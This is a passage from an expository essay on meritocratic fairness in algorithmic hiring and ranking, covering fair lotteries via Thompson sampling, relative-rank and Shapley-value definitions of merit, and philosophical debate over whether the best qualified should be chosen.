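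An employer can achieve full fairness by drawing one possible level of merit for every applicant from the posterior, then ranking the applicants by their draws. This is called Thompson sampling, after William R. Thompson, whose 1933 paper began the study of bandit problems. The drawn merits follow the same distribution as the employer's beliefs about the real ones, so each applicant lands in the top k with exactly the probability the employer assigns to their belonging there. The employer has to draw all the merits together because they may be related, for instance if several applicants took the same class with a generous teacher.

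An applicant's chance of each position is the same under every fully fair ranking. Exactly k people are in the top k, so across all applicants, the chances of being ranked there and the probabilities of belonging there each add up to k. If everyone's chance is at least their probability of belonging there, as full fairness requires, nobody can get a higher chance. The employer therefore cannot reduce the loss from full fairness by choosing a different lottery.

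When φ is below 1, a φ-fair policy can serve the employer as well as one chosen without regard to fairness. Singh and colleagues give an example with two equally valuable places and three applicants, one who certainly has a merit of 1 and two who each have a merit of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The employer does best by always including the first applicant and filling the other place by coin toss. If it also tosses a coin to decide which of the two it ranks first, the policy is 6/7-fair with no loss to the employer. The first applicant then tops the ranking with probability 1/2, which is 6/7 of the 7/12 probability that this applicant is the best when ties are broken at random. For larger problems, they find the φ-fair policy that is best for the employer with a linear program, a standard optimization method that remains practical for several hundred applicants.

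### What the lottery costs

Singh and colleagues first used MovieLens, a dataset with 100,000 ratings of 9,000 movies by 600 users, to measure how much utility a fair ranking loses. They defined a movie's merit as its average rating. For each of 18 genres, they picked 40 movies at random and used only a tenth of the ratings, so that it was uncertain which movies were better. They then compared a ranking by expected rating with a fully fair ranking by Thompson sampling. They measured utility by adding up the movies' merits, with more weight on higher positions. The fair ranking's utility was less than one percentage point lower, and never more than 2 percent lower under other settings.

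They note that the industry considers a 2 percent drop substantial. The measure also penalizes mistakes lightly, because even a bad movie has a positive rating and so adds to the score when placed at the top of the list. If average ratings have a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6, shuffling all 40 movies at random would lower the score by only about 6 percent. Mistakes at the top would matter more to an employer with one job to fill.

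Their field experiment used a paper recommender at KDD 2020, a data science conference held online. They randomly assigned the 923 people who signed up to one of two rankings, though only 461 people used the recommender. One ranking sorted the conference's papers by how well they matched the user's research. The other added random variation to the match scores, with more variation for papers that matched nobody well. Singh and colleagues reasoned that somebody must want to read these papers, since reviewers had accepted them, but the system could not identify those readers.

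| | Sorted by score | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 213 | 248 |
| Pages of recommendations viewed, per user | 10.81 | 10.80 |
| Abstracts read, per user | 3.72 | 2.68 |
| Papers added to calendar, per user | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| PDFs read, per user | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bookmarks, per user | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The fair ranking roughly halved the number of papers in the least-seen group. None of the differences in user activity was statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the fair ranking did not appear to be much worse for users. But the experiment was too small to rule out a sizable loss. Users with the fair ranking read 28 percent fewer abstracts and added 41 percent fewer papers to their calendars, although they bookmarked nearly twice as many.

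### Does a lottery wrong the applicant who is probably better?

When there is only one job, a lottery can harm an individual candidate. In the example with averages of 5.36 and 5.00, an employer that always chooses A gets the better worker 60 percent of the time. A 60/40 lottery does so only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and A can object that the job may go to someone who is probably worse. But the lottery also gives B, who has the lower average, a 40 percent chance of the job, and B may be the better worker.

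Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend lotteries with a theory from the philosopher John Broome. On this theory, someone has a claim to a good if fairness is the reason they are owed it. A claim can rest on need, desert or merit, and a stronger claim does not cancel a weaker one. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, one with a 51 percent chance of survival and the other with a 49 percent chance. Broome would say that giving the kidney to the first patient without a lottery ignores the second patient's claim. A lottery weighted by the strength of the claims gives the second patient at least a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction".

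Broome's argument supports a different lottery from the one Singh and colleagues propose. Broome weights each applicant's chance by the strength of their claim, whereas Singh and colleagues weight it by the probability that the applicant is the better one. If claims are proportional to expected performance, A's chance in the example is 52 percent rather than 60 percent. Broome's argument also applies when the selector knows everyone's merit exactly, in which case the axiom of Singh and colleagues requires no lottery.

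The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that weighted lotteries are unfair when claims are very unequal. In Jain and colleagues' version, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 99 percent chance of survival while the other has 1 percent. If the second patient won the kidney, the first would have a serious complaint. Jain and colleagues accept the objection and propose a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims succeed automatically, the weakest fail, and only people near the cut-off enter the draw.

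One test of partial lotteries used Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance, 44 percent of whom stayed unemployed for at least a year. The test considered a hypothetical program with places for a quarter of these people, meant for those who would otherwise be unemployed that long. When the program picked the people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3 percent of its places went to people it was meant for, averaged over three prediction models. Filling half of the places by lottery among people near the cut-off lowered this share by only 0.8 percentage points.

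Another version led to an even smaller loss. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different samples of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 selected. They filled the remaining places by a lottery, weighted by the share of models that selected each person. With one type of model, the lottery filled 32 percent of the places and the loss was 0.2 points. But the lottery helps only people whom some models select and others reject, so someone whom all 11 wrongly reject still has no chance.

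The case for lotteries is stronger when an applicant faces many selectors. If five employers each choose between A and B using the same ranking, which puts A first, all five reject B. If each employer instead holds an independent lottery that gives B a 40 percent chance, the probability that all five reject B is about 8 percent. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations with at least three selectors, lotteries that lowered expected utility by 2 percent reduced the share of people rejected by every selector by more than 20 percent. They do not defend lotteries in criminal trials, where a court judges each defendant separately and nobody is competing for a scarce good.

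Singh and colleagues concede that a lottery is less satisfying when it happens only once. Two equally promising applicants have equal chances before a coin toss, but afterwards only one has the job. Outsiders also can't verify that a single choice was random. They reply that the usual alternative is no fairer, because choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is also essentially random, even if the rule is easier to defend.

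Singh and colleagues also argue that lotteries give selectors a reason to collect better information. Suppose a job site knows that one majority candidate has a merit of 1. It also knows that one of ten minority candidates has a merit of 1.1 and the other nine have a merit of 0, but not which one is best. An unconstrained site recommends the majority candidate and gets 1, so identifying the best minority candidate would gain it only 0.1. A fully fair site must recommend each minority candidate with probability 1/10 and gets 0.11 on average, so the same information would gain it 0.99. They did not prove that fairness always strengthens this incentive. Until the fair site gets the information, it also recommends someone with no merit nine times out of ten and never recommends the candidate it knows to be good. A partial lottery or a lower φ would reduce these losses but also weaken the incentive.

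### When the posterior is wrong

A lottery based on a biased posterior gives people biased chances. Suppose the candidate with a foreign accent has an expected rating of 3.8 but an expected true quality of 4.3, while a rival has 4.0 for both. If true quality varies around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5, the first candidate has a 66 percent probability of being better, but an employer that believes the ratings will give her a 39 percent chance. This is still better than no chance, which meritocratic fairness would permit. But if the employer could predict ratings more precisely, her chance would fall further.

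Singh and colleagues agree that a biased posterior makes their ranking unfair. They argue that every selection method contains judgments about merit, and that the best place for these judgments is the posterior, where others can inspect and dispute them. If a college thinks tutoring inflates test scores, they would prefer that it state how probable each level of merit is, given an applicant's score and wealth, rather than subtract points from wealthy applicants' scores. This makes the college's assumption easier to challenge, but the college still needs evidence about true quality to settle the dispute.

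A selector can also underestimate the uncertainty about merit. If the employer in the first example believed that performance varied with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, it would calculate a 99 percent probability that A is better, and A would win the lottery almost every time. The uncertainty can also differ between groups, as it did for the employer with the noisy test. For such cases, *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) proposes a ranking that works like a fair lottery among the suitable candidates of each group.

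Selectors that do not trust their probabilities can use intervals instead. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) presents MERIT, a method for peer review and grant funding. It chooses the lottery that selects as many of the truly best candidates as possible, on average, in the worst case consistent with the intervals. If two candidates' intervals overlap and there is one place, this criterion gives each a one-half chance, as the method of Joseph and colleagues does. But in the earlier example of three chained applicants, with intervals of 0.70 to 0.90, 0.55 to 0.75 and 0.40 to 0.60, the third cannot be the best. The criterion therefore gives the first two a one-half chance each and the third none. This violates meritocratic fairness, because the second and third could be equally good.

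### Evidence-based rankings

*Learning from Outcomes* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2019) considers whether a selector can check its ranking against recorded outcomes. The records show only whether each person succeeded, such as whether a student graduated within four years, so they cannot establish that a ranking treats each individual correctly. The paper therefore protects a large collection of overlapping groups, which the selector must be able to identify from the data.

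They propose two definitions:

- **Domination-compatibility** applies when a ranking clearly favors one group over another. For groups of equal size, this means that each member of the first can be paired with a lower-ranked member of the second. The first group's average success rate must then be at least as high as the second's, within a small tolerance.
- **Evidence-consistency** requires a single set of scores that fits the ranking and whose average in every group matches that group's success rate, within a small tolerance.

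Evidence-consistency implies domination-compatibility if the tolerance for domination-compatibility is twice the tolerance for evidence-consistency. But even an evidence-consistent ranking can be badly unfair. Suppose every member of group A has an 80 percent chance of success and everyone else has a 50 percent chance. A selector gives each member of group A a score of 0.8 and everyone else a score of 0 or 1 by coin toss. The average scores are right for every large group chosen in advance, but about half of the people outside group A rank above its members despite being less likely to succeed.

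To rule this out, Dwork, Kim and colleagues also apply the definitions to the groups that the ranking creates, such as everyone with a score of 1. The two definitions then become equivalent, apart from the tolerance. A selector can satisfy them with multicalibrated scores, which means that in every group, about 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 succeed, and likewise for every other score.

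Such scores are also a better basis for a lottery. Devic, Korolova and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions*, prove that if the predicted probabilities are multicalibrated, the rankings of Singh and colleagues satisfy a corresponding guarantee for the same groups at every position. They also prove that small changes in the predictions change these rankings only slightly. A ranking without a lottery can be this stable only if it ignores the predictions, because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can reverse their order.

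These guarantees concern recorded outcomes, so if a lender records late payments as defaults for only one group, multicalibrated scores will reproduce the error. The guarantees also cannot make up for missing features. In an example from Dwork, Kim and colleagues, students at a wealthy high school can take advanced courses and students at a poor one cannot, so students at the poor school who would have excelled in them cannot show it.

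## Other definitions of quality: rank within a group and contribution to a team

A lottery weighted by the probability that one applicant is better than another still requires a common scale of quality. Suppose a university department can fill three faculty posts in any subfield. Citation counts and the style of recommendation letters differ so much between subfields that it is unclear how to compare a theorist with an engineer. Kearns, Roth and Wu (2017), in *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection*, propose comparing each candidate with others in the same field. They define quality as relative rank, the share of a candidate's own population that he or she outperforms.

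Ranking applicants within their own populations can reverse their order by score. Suppose a college has two applicants from different populations. The first scored 1,400, which is better than 90 percent of his population. The second scored 1,250, which is better than 95 percent of hers. The second has the higher relative rank, so a college that defines quality this way is not allowed to give the first a higher chance of admission. Kearns and colleagues note that some affirmative action policies rest on the claim that SAT scores are not comparable between groups, as in the earlier tutoring example.

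In their model, the selector sees every applicant's score before choosing, and within a population a higher score always means higher quality. But the selector sees only this year's applicants, not the whole population. If ten theorists apply, there is an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) that the best of them is below the 80th percentile of all theorists.

### Three versions of the rule

Kearns and colleagues distinguish three versions of meritocratic fairness by how much an applicant could know and still have no complaint. In the table, n people apply for k places, and regret is the shortfall in the average relative rank of the people selected. The regret values are for populations of similar size.

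| Version | What it promises the better of two people | What an applicant may know | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante | At least as high a chance, averaged over all the rivals who might have applied | Nothing about the other applicants | About 1/n, if the populations are equally large |
| Ex-interim, exact | At least as high a chance, given the people who did apply | All the applicants, but not the result | Does not shrink as n grows |
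| Ex-interim, approximate | The worse person's chance is at most e^ε times as high | All the applicants, but not the result | About √k/n |
| Ex-post | A place whenever the worse person gets one | All the applicants and the result | Impossible to guarantee |

The exact ex-interim version is the 2016 rule with quality defined as relative rank. The ex-ante version is much easier to satisfy. If the populations are equally large, the selector can pick the people who rank highest among this year's applicants from their own population.

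The exact ex-interim version reduces the quality of selections so much because it creates chains like those in the 2016 paper. Suppose that scores in two populations are normally distributed and that m people apply from each. The selector can estimate each population's average only to within about 1/√m standard deviations. If a theorist is slightly further above the estimated average for theorists than an engineer is above the average for engineers, the engineer could still have the higher true rank, so the two need equal chances. Pairs like this link most of the pool in a chain. With more applicants, the differences that require equal chances get smaller, but so do the gaps between neighboring applicants, so the chain never breaks. Kearns and colleagues prove that a selector with more than about √m places to fill must then choose almost at random.

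Their algorithm for the approximate version, FairTop, works in three steps:

1. For each applicant, it calculates the share of applicants from the same population who scored at least as well.
2. It divides this share by the width of its confidence interval. The better of two people can then be behind by at most one point.
3. It adds random noise to every result and selects the k people with the lowest totals.

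The noise makes a one-point difference matter little, so the worse person's chance of selection can exceed the better person's by at most the permitted factor. In a simulation with 150 applicants, 15 places and ε = 10, that factor was about 22,000, which is no real protection, but the largest ratio that occurred was only 1.56. The average relative rank of the people selected was about 0.20 below the best possible, which is a large loss. Picking the highest-ranked applicants without noise came much closer to the best possible average, but it failed to find the true top 15 in about 87 percent of trials. An employer that hires every year can do better, because it can compare new applicants with all the earlier ones.

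### When equal ranks mean equal merit

Relative rank is a sound measure of merit only if the populations are equally able. Suppose scores in both of the college's populations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 150. If 1,400 is the 90th percentile of the first population, its average is about 1,208. If 1,250 is the 95th percentile of the second, its average is about 1,003, which is about 205 points lower.

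If the test underrates everyone in the second population by 205 points, the two populations are equally able. The second applicant's corrected score is then 1,455 rather than 1,250, and she is better. If only 100 points of the gap come from tutoring and the rest reflects a real difference in preparation, her corrected score is 1,350, and the first applicant is better. Ranking within each population orders the two applicants correctly only if at least 150 of the 205 points, or 73 percent, are measurement error. A college that treats rank as merit assumes that all 205 points are error, which is a form of the "we're all equal" axiom.

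An applicant's rank also depends on who else is in the population. If the weaker half of the first population stopped applying and the college ranked only those who applied, the first applicant would fall from the 90th percentile to the 80th without having changed.

The economist John Roemer compares people within groups for a different reason. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) explains that Roemer wants to measure effort, and that he argues the distribution of effort in a group is a fact about the group's circumstances rather than about any member. In the paper's example, two women have five and three years of education, and two men have seven and five. The woman with five years and the man with seven both rank first among applicants of their gender, so they should have the same prospects. The man with five years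 may get a worse job than the woman with five.

Roemer's argument allows that the groups would perform differently today, but it requires that the whole difference be due to circumstances. It also changes what the selector measures. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, object that employers need people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified in other circumstances. They are more sympathetic to ranking within groups in college admissions, because a college exists partly to develop its students' abilities.

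American employment agencies used relative rank on a large scale in the 1980s. They gave job seekers the General Aptitude Test Battery, then converted each score into a percentile within the person's group (Black, Hispanic or all other workers). A Black applicant who scored 283 and a white applicant who scored 327 could both be at the 70th percentile, and the agencies referred them to employers on equal terms. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* warns that employers might wrongly take equal percentiles to mean equal expected performance. It also reports that using a single formula to predict all workers' performance from their scores, if anything, slightly overestimated how well Black workers would do. This is evidence against treating the whole gap in scores as measurement error, although the measure of performance was supervisors' ratings, which may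 themselves be biased.

The committee still recommended adjusting minority applicants' scores. It estimated the test's validity at only 0.30, so the test would reject many people who could do the job, and these mistakes would affect the lower-scoring group most. In one study of carpenters, 8 of the 16 Black workers with good ratings scored below an arbitrary cut-off, compared with 11 of the 71 white workers with good ratings. This argument for adjusting scores does not assume that the groups are equally able. Congress outlawed the practice in 1991. At the time, about 600,000 applicants a year took the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*.

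Relative rank does not require the assumption that all applicants are measured on one scale. It still requires errors to average out equally, but only within each group. If supervisors deduct half a point from everyone with a foreign accent, the order among people with accents stays the same, but if they deduct more for a strong accent than for a slight one, relative rank will be wrong too. The selector must still record the right thing, since ranking help desk staff within groups by the number of calls they close would reward those who rush their callers.

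### Learning relative rank from outcomes

An employer usually has to learn how applicants' features relate to their performance. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues, 2022) extends relative rank to this case. In its basic model, one candidate from each of K groups applies in every round. A candidate's expected outcome is a weighted sum of d features, as in the 2017 model of Joseph and colleagues. The employer sees outcomes only for the people it hires. A policy is "group meritocratic fair" if it always hires the candidate with the highest relative rank.

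No employer can do this before it has learned the weights and the distribution of expected outcomes in each group. Grazzi and colleagues therefore measure "fair regret", which adds up how far the rank of each person hired falls short of the best rank available that day. Their algorithm, Fair-Greedy, divides its records into an earlier and a later half. In each round it

1. estimates the weights by ridge regression from the people it hired in the earlier half,
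2. uses these weights to predict an outcome for every candidate in the later half, including those it rejected,
3. calculates the share of earlier candidates from the same group whom each of today's candidates outperforms, according to these predictions,
4. hires the candidate with the highest share, breaking ties by lot.

The best candidate by relative rank is equally likely to come from any group, so a policy that follows relative rank hires from each group about equally often. It therefore satisfies statistical parity on average. It also keeps getting data on every group, so the algorithm needs no bonus for unfamiliar applicants and no opening phase of lotteries.

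Ignoring logarithmic factors, fair regret over T rounds is at most of order K³ + √(dT). The average shortfall in rank therefore shrinks toward zero as T grows, but individual rounds can still be unfair, which the rule of Joseph and colleagues forbids. The proof assumes that each group's candidates come from an unchanging population, that outcomes vary continuously, and that candidates from different groups are independent. The last condition would fail if, for example, a recession changed who applied from every group at once.

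Fair regret and ordinary regret can conflict. Suppose every candidate from one group would outperform every candidate from the others. An employer that wants the best outcomes will always hire from that group, while a group meritocratic policy will hire from each group equally often. Each policy's regret, measured by the other's standard, then grows in proportion to T.

Grazzi and colleagues tested their algorithm, Fair-Greedy, on American census data. Each round had ten candidates drawn at random from the six largest ethnic groups, and a candidate's quality was their estimated income. Fair-Greedy had the lowest fair regret of the four methods tested, and its ordinary regret was lower than that of random selection. It chose about the same percentage of candidates from every group, whereas a standard algorithm based on confidence bounds chose smaller percentages from four of the six.

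When income is the measure of quality, ranking people within their group would cancel out discrimination that lowered everyone's pay in the group by the same proportion. If discrimination affected some members more than others, the algorithm would learn to rank those members too low. Fair-Greedy also assumes that the features contain what matters and that a weighted sum of them can represent quality. FairTop needs neither assumption because it starts from a score.

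### When the best individuals are not the best team

The definitions so far assume that an applicant's quality doesn't depend on who else gets a job. Suppose the help desk has two vacancies and three candidates. Callers report 110 kinds of fault. Ana can fix 60 of them, Ben 55 and Maya 40. Ana and Ben have similar training, so 45 of the faults they can fix are the same. Neither of them can fix any of Maya's 40.

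| Team | Faults that someone on the team can fix |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 70 |
| Ben and Maya | 95 |
| Ana and Maya | 100 |

If quality is the number of faults a person can fix alone, the two best individuals form the worst team. Meritocratic fairness would then forbid the company from giving Maya a higher chance of selection than Ben, even though Maya can fix 40 faults that Ana can't and Ben can fix only 10.

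Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues (2022), in *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection*, therefore measure merit by expected marginal contribution. Write U(S) for the expected value of selecting the set S, and π(S) for the probability that the selector's policy picks S. The expected marginal contribution of person i is then

the sum over all sets S of π(S) · [U(S with i added) − U(S)].

This is the gain from changing the policy so that it always includes i. The gain depends on the policy, because a person who works well only with Ana contributes little if the company rarely hires Ana.

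They call a policy meritocratic if it meets two conditions:

- **Swap stability.** If i has a higher chance than j, then on average over the policy's selections, including i and not j must be at least as good as including j and not i.
- **Local stability.** Nobody's guaranteed inclusion would raise the expected value of the selection.

Swap stability is closely related to the rule of Joseph and colleagues. If a team's value is the sum of its members' qualities, the other members cancel out of the comparison, and i may have a higher chance of selection than j only if i is at least as good. In that case, the only difference between the two rules is that swap stability allows unequal chances for two people of equal quality.

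A policy that always picks the same best team meets both conditions, but so do some bad policies. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, an employer wants to hire two engineers. Alice and Bob together are worth 2, Alice and Carlos 1, Carlos and David 1, and every other selection 0. Always hiring Carlos and David counts as meritocratic, because replacing either of them with one other person would not improve the team. The definition does not treat Alice's exclusion as unfair, even though she belongs to the best team. I think this is a serious weakness in a standard of merit, since an employer could satisfy it by always hiring the same mediocre team.

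They also simulated admissions to a Norwegian master's program, using real application records and exam grades from 2017 to 2020. The college had 200 applicants and wanted a class with good results in each of three courses. When it could decide on each applicant separately, it came close to satisfying both conditions and achieved high expected value. When it had to score everyone by one formula based on high school results, the value fell sharply and the policy often violated swap stability. Requiring similar admission rates for men and women also lowered the value and increased the violations. Colleges may still prefer a formula, because applicants can understand it and know what they need to achieve.

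A person may contribute more to a team than his or her individual skills predict. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, randomly assigned people to several teams and predicted each team's performance from its members' skills. Some people consistently made their teams do better than predicted. They scored higher on a test of social intelligence but did not differ in IQ, personality, education or gender. This suggests that employers miss part of what a person adds to a team when they test people one at a time. However, an employer can rarely move people between teams at random to measure that contribution.

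Defining quality as expected marginal contribution removes the assumption that each applicant has a fixed level of quality before anyone is chosen. But it makes the remaining assumptions harder to satisfy, because the selector must predict the value of teams. With 20 applicants and five jobs, there are 15,504 possible teams. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the predictive model as given and say that they do not examine whether it is biased.

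### Selecting in proportion to the Shapley value

The Shapley value, from game theory, measures contribution without reference to a particular policy. It imagines that people join a team one at a time and averages what each person adds over all possible orders. For M people and a value function V, the Shapley value of person i is

φ_i = the sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [V(S with i added) − V(S)],

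where |S| is the number of people in S. For example, Ana adds 60 faults if she joins first or after Maya alone, and 15 if Ben is already there. Each happens in half of the six possible orders, so her Shapley value is 37.5.

The help desk has only two vacancies, so the three people will never all work together. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* defines a version of the Shapley value for this situation, the K-Shapley value, which uses only teams of up to K people. It averages a person's Shapley value over all the teams of size K that the person could join.

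| Candidate | Faults fixed alone | Shapley value | K-Shapley value for K = 2 | Chance of a job in proportion to the K-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 37.5 | 48.75 | 74% |
| Ben | 55 | 32.5 | 43.75 | 66% |
| Maya | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60% |

The ordinary Shapley value puts Maya first because her skills never duplicate anyone else's. The K-Shapley value puts her last because Ana and Ben lose value only when they are paired with each other. Selecting in proportion to the K-Shapley value gives an average of 86.8 faults, slightly fewer than picking two of the three at random (88.3) and far fewer than the best team (100). A fair reward for past contributions is therefore not always a good guide to hiring.

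The paper defines merit as the K-Shapley value and meritocratic fairness as selection in proportion to merit. This target is stricter than the rule of Joseph and colleagues, because Ana's chance of selection must be exactly 48.75/40 times Maya's. As with Fair-Greedy, individual rounds can still be unfair while the algorithm is learning.

The algorithm observes only a team's total result, not what each member did. It draws a team, adds the members one at a time in random order, and credits each new member with the change in the total. Because it draws some teams more often than others, it gives more weight to results from teams it draws less often. It also sometimes picks a team completely at random, so that every team is drawn often enough to learn about. Its unfairness over T rounds is at most of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can achieve a lower order.

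These results assume that adding someone never makes a team worse, which rules out cases where a colleague is disruptive. They also assume that every person's contribution is above some minimum. In one experiment, the algorithm chose ten people at a time from a network of 534 Facebook users to spread a message, and its selections came closer to the target than those of the other methods tested. But the experiments ran for up to 100 million rounds, far more than any employer could run.

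Bei, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to dividing resources in *Fair Division by Contribution*. They define a person's entitlement as their Shapley value, which is their expected marginal contribution to the greatest total value the group can produce. They look for the closest approximation because giving everyone exactly this amount is generally impossible without payments between people.

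An employer that uses the K-Shapley value doesn't need a separate outcome for each person, but the team's recorded outcome must still be accurate. If callers give lower ratings to any team that includes someone with a foreign accent, the algorithm will subtract the difference from that person's contribution. Prejudiced colleagues can also lower someone's measured contribution, even when the records are accurate. If they refuse to share what they know with a new member, the team really will do worse when she joins.

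## Is it fair to prefer the better qualified?

Suppose that an employer could solve every problem of measurement, so that it knew exactly how well each applicant would do in the job. It could still ask whether it ought to follow the rule. Joseph and colleagues present the rule as a minimal condition of fairness, but it forbids some choices that many people consider fair, such as giving a place to a slightly weaker applicant who had a much harder start in life. The case for the rule rests on three claims:

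1. It is unfair to put a less qualified applicant ahead of a more qualified one.
2. The more qualified applicant is the one with the better expected performance, as the selector records it.
3. Qualifications count in full, however the applicant came to have them.

The rule also requires equal chances for equally qualified applicants. This depends on a further claim, that favoring one of them over another is unfair. Philosophers dispute the three claims on the list, and European law has allowed exceptions to the claim about equally qualified applicants.

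### Why put the better qualified first?

Many philosophers hold that choosing by merit makes a selection fairer, other things being equal, and that departing from merit therefore needs a justification. Wisniewska (2024), in *Merit and Reaction Qualifications*, describes this as a common assumption, though she lists Iris Marion Young and Deborah Hellman among the skeptics. Defenders of merit appeal to efficiency, desert or respect for the applicants.

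According to the efficiency argument, callers, patients and students do better when the best people get the jobs. That is a good reason to want the best applicant, but it does not support the rule as Joseph and colleagues wrote it. The rule allows a company to fill every vacancy by lottery, which would waste a great deal of talent, and forbids it from always breaking exact ties in favor of one group, even though no talent would be lost.

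David Miller argues from desert in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999). He says a job's pay and standing ought to go to the person whose work will earn them, and the best-qualified applicant is most likely to do that work. Thomas Mulligan, in *Justice and the Meritocratic State* (2018), bases his whole account of justice on desert, though he requires equal opportunity as well as selection by merit. A common objection is that people deserve things for what they have done, and an applicant has not yet done anything in the job. Expected performance also depends partly on talents that nobody earned. If desert does give the best applicant a claim to the job, meritocratic fairness is too weak, because it lets the employer draw lots instead of choosing that applicant.

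George Sher's argument is about how a selector treats people. An employer that chooses on merit responds to what applicants can do, while one that hires the owner's nephew acts as if everyone else's abilities didn't matter. This explains why losing to the nephew is more insulting than losing to a better applicant. But a lottery among all applicants also ignores their abilities.

A more modest idea of fairness fits the rule better. Wisniewska calls a procedure fair if the selector can justify it to everyone who takes part, which means that no applicant is at a disadvantage relative to another without good reason. In a lottery with equal chances, nobody is at a disadvantage. Otherwise, an applicant can ask for the reason when someone equally or less qualified has a better chance. However, this idea does not establish that merit is the only good reason.

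She values selection by merit largely because it helps to secure transparency and protection against discrimination. Transparency means that people know in advance what selectors will look for, so they can train for it and plan a career. A hospital that tested nurses on their ability to write JavaScript or play a Chopin nocturne would treat them unfairly, because no nurse could have expected it. She still counts departures from merit as unfair, but her two reasons do not apply to all of them. Suppose a college has announced for twenty years that, among applicants within ten points of its cut-off, it takes those from the poorest families first. Applicants can plan for this policy, and it breaks no widely accepted norm against discrimination, but the meritocratic rule still forbids it if the points measure quality.

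Shlomi Segall denies that being the best qualified gives anyone a claim to a job. In *Should the Best Qualified Be Appointed?* (2012), he argues that justice in hiring consists in reducing disadvantages caused by bad luck and not discriminating. On this view, an applicant who loses to a slightly weaker but much poorer rival has reason to be disappointed but has not suffered an injustice. One objection is that the loser may have spent years training because selectors had promised to choose by merit. If they did promise this, the objection is sound, but the unfairness lies in breaking the promise. A selector that announced a different policy early enough would not be unfair in this way.

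American law gives the first claim some support. In their November 2016 draft, *Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues quote the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had made job qualifications "the controlling factor" and that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". To apply this standard, an employer has to know what the job involves, and its records may not show that.

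### Sales lost to customers' prejudice

Wisniewska tests theories of merit with the case of a shoe store choosing between a white and a Black applicant for a sales job. The owner has no racial prejudice, but many of the customers do. Suppose that 100 people come in each day, and that the Black applicant is the better salesman but half of the customers refuse to let him serve them.

| | White applicant | Black applicant |
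|---|---|---|
| Customers who accept service | 100 | 50 |
| Share of them who buy a pair | 30% | 40% |
| Pairs sold per day | 30 | 20 |

If the store measures quality by sales, the white applicant has a quality of 30 and the Black applicant has a quality of 20. Both numbers are correct, and more data would confirm them. Under the rule, the owner may hire the white applicant for certain or draw lots, but she may not give the Black applicant the better chance. Yet few people would say the white applicant merits the job more.

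Alan Wertheimer wrote about this question in 1983. Philosophers now distinguish technical qualifications, the skills people get from training or experience, from reaction qualifications, which concern how others respond to a person. An employer cannot ignore reactions entirely, since a comedian who gets no laughs is bad at the job, but it is hard to decide which reactions should count as qualifications.

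Most proposed answers tell selectors to disregard a reaction if there is a strong moral reason to do so. Miller and Segall consider where the reaction comes from, and exclude reactions that come from prejudice. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen starts from the duties of customers. If customers should not choose a salesperson by race, employers should not make that choice for them. Andrew Mason combines these approaches. For Mason, selectors have a weighty reason to disregard a reaction if any of the following is true:

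- It comes from a culpable failure to see some applicants as moral equals.
- It expresses an objectionable meaning, even if nobody is to blame.
- Counting it would unfairly disadvantage some applicants.
- Counting it would make existing unfair disadvantages worse, or contribute to violations of rights.

Other considerations can sometimes outweigh this reason.

Wisniewska thinks this approach excludes too much. In her example, two singers are equally good at singing and performing, and a record label signs the better-looking one because audiences will like her more. Mason's view would probably rule out the choice, because interviewers already favor attractive people and norms about looks are a greater burden on women. Wisniewska agrees that the standard is open to criticism but denies that the label treated the singers unfairly by applying it, since people generally understand looks to be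 part of a pop singer's job.

She proposes that a reaction counts toward merit only if relying on it matches what people widely take the job to involve and does not violate the community's accepted norms against discrimination. The shoe store's choice fails both tests. Race is not part of selling shoes, even though it affects how many the store sells. A salesperson who blackmailed customers into buying would also sell more without being better at the job. If the record label's idea of good looks amounted to a preference for white singers, its choice would fail the second test, even if every singer expected it.

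These tests make merit depend on what a society currently believes. She accepts that they would not work in a society with no norms against discrimination, and that bias against larger people is a hard case because the norm against it is still forming. Her argument about planning is also weaker for looks than for skills, because a plain-looking singer who knows the standard cannot do much to meet it, but can at least choose another career.

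On any of these accounts, somebody has to make a decision that an algorithm cannot learn from sales figures. If the shoe store's owner decides that customers' refusals should not count, she can measure quality as the share of served customers who buy. The Black applicant then scores 0.4 and the white applicant 0.3, so the rule protects the Black applicant. If she hires him, the store sells ten fewer pairs a day through no fault of hers, which is an argument for a law that binds her competitors too.

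Both definitions of quality therefore create a problem for the rule. If quality is the outcome the employer is expected to record, a bandit problem contains everything needed to apply the rule, but it is no longer plausible that preferring the applicant with the lower number is always unfair. If quality is merit in a moral sense, that claim is more plausible, but somebody has to decide what merit includes before the algorithm makes its first choice. The first definition had seemed to make such outside judgments unnecessary.

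### How people came to be qualified

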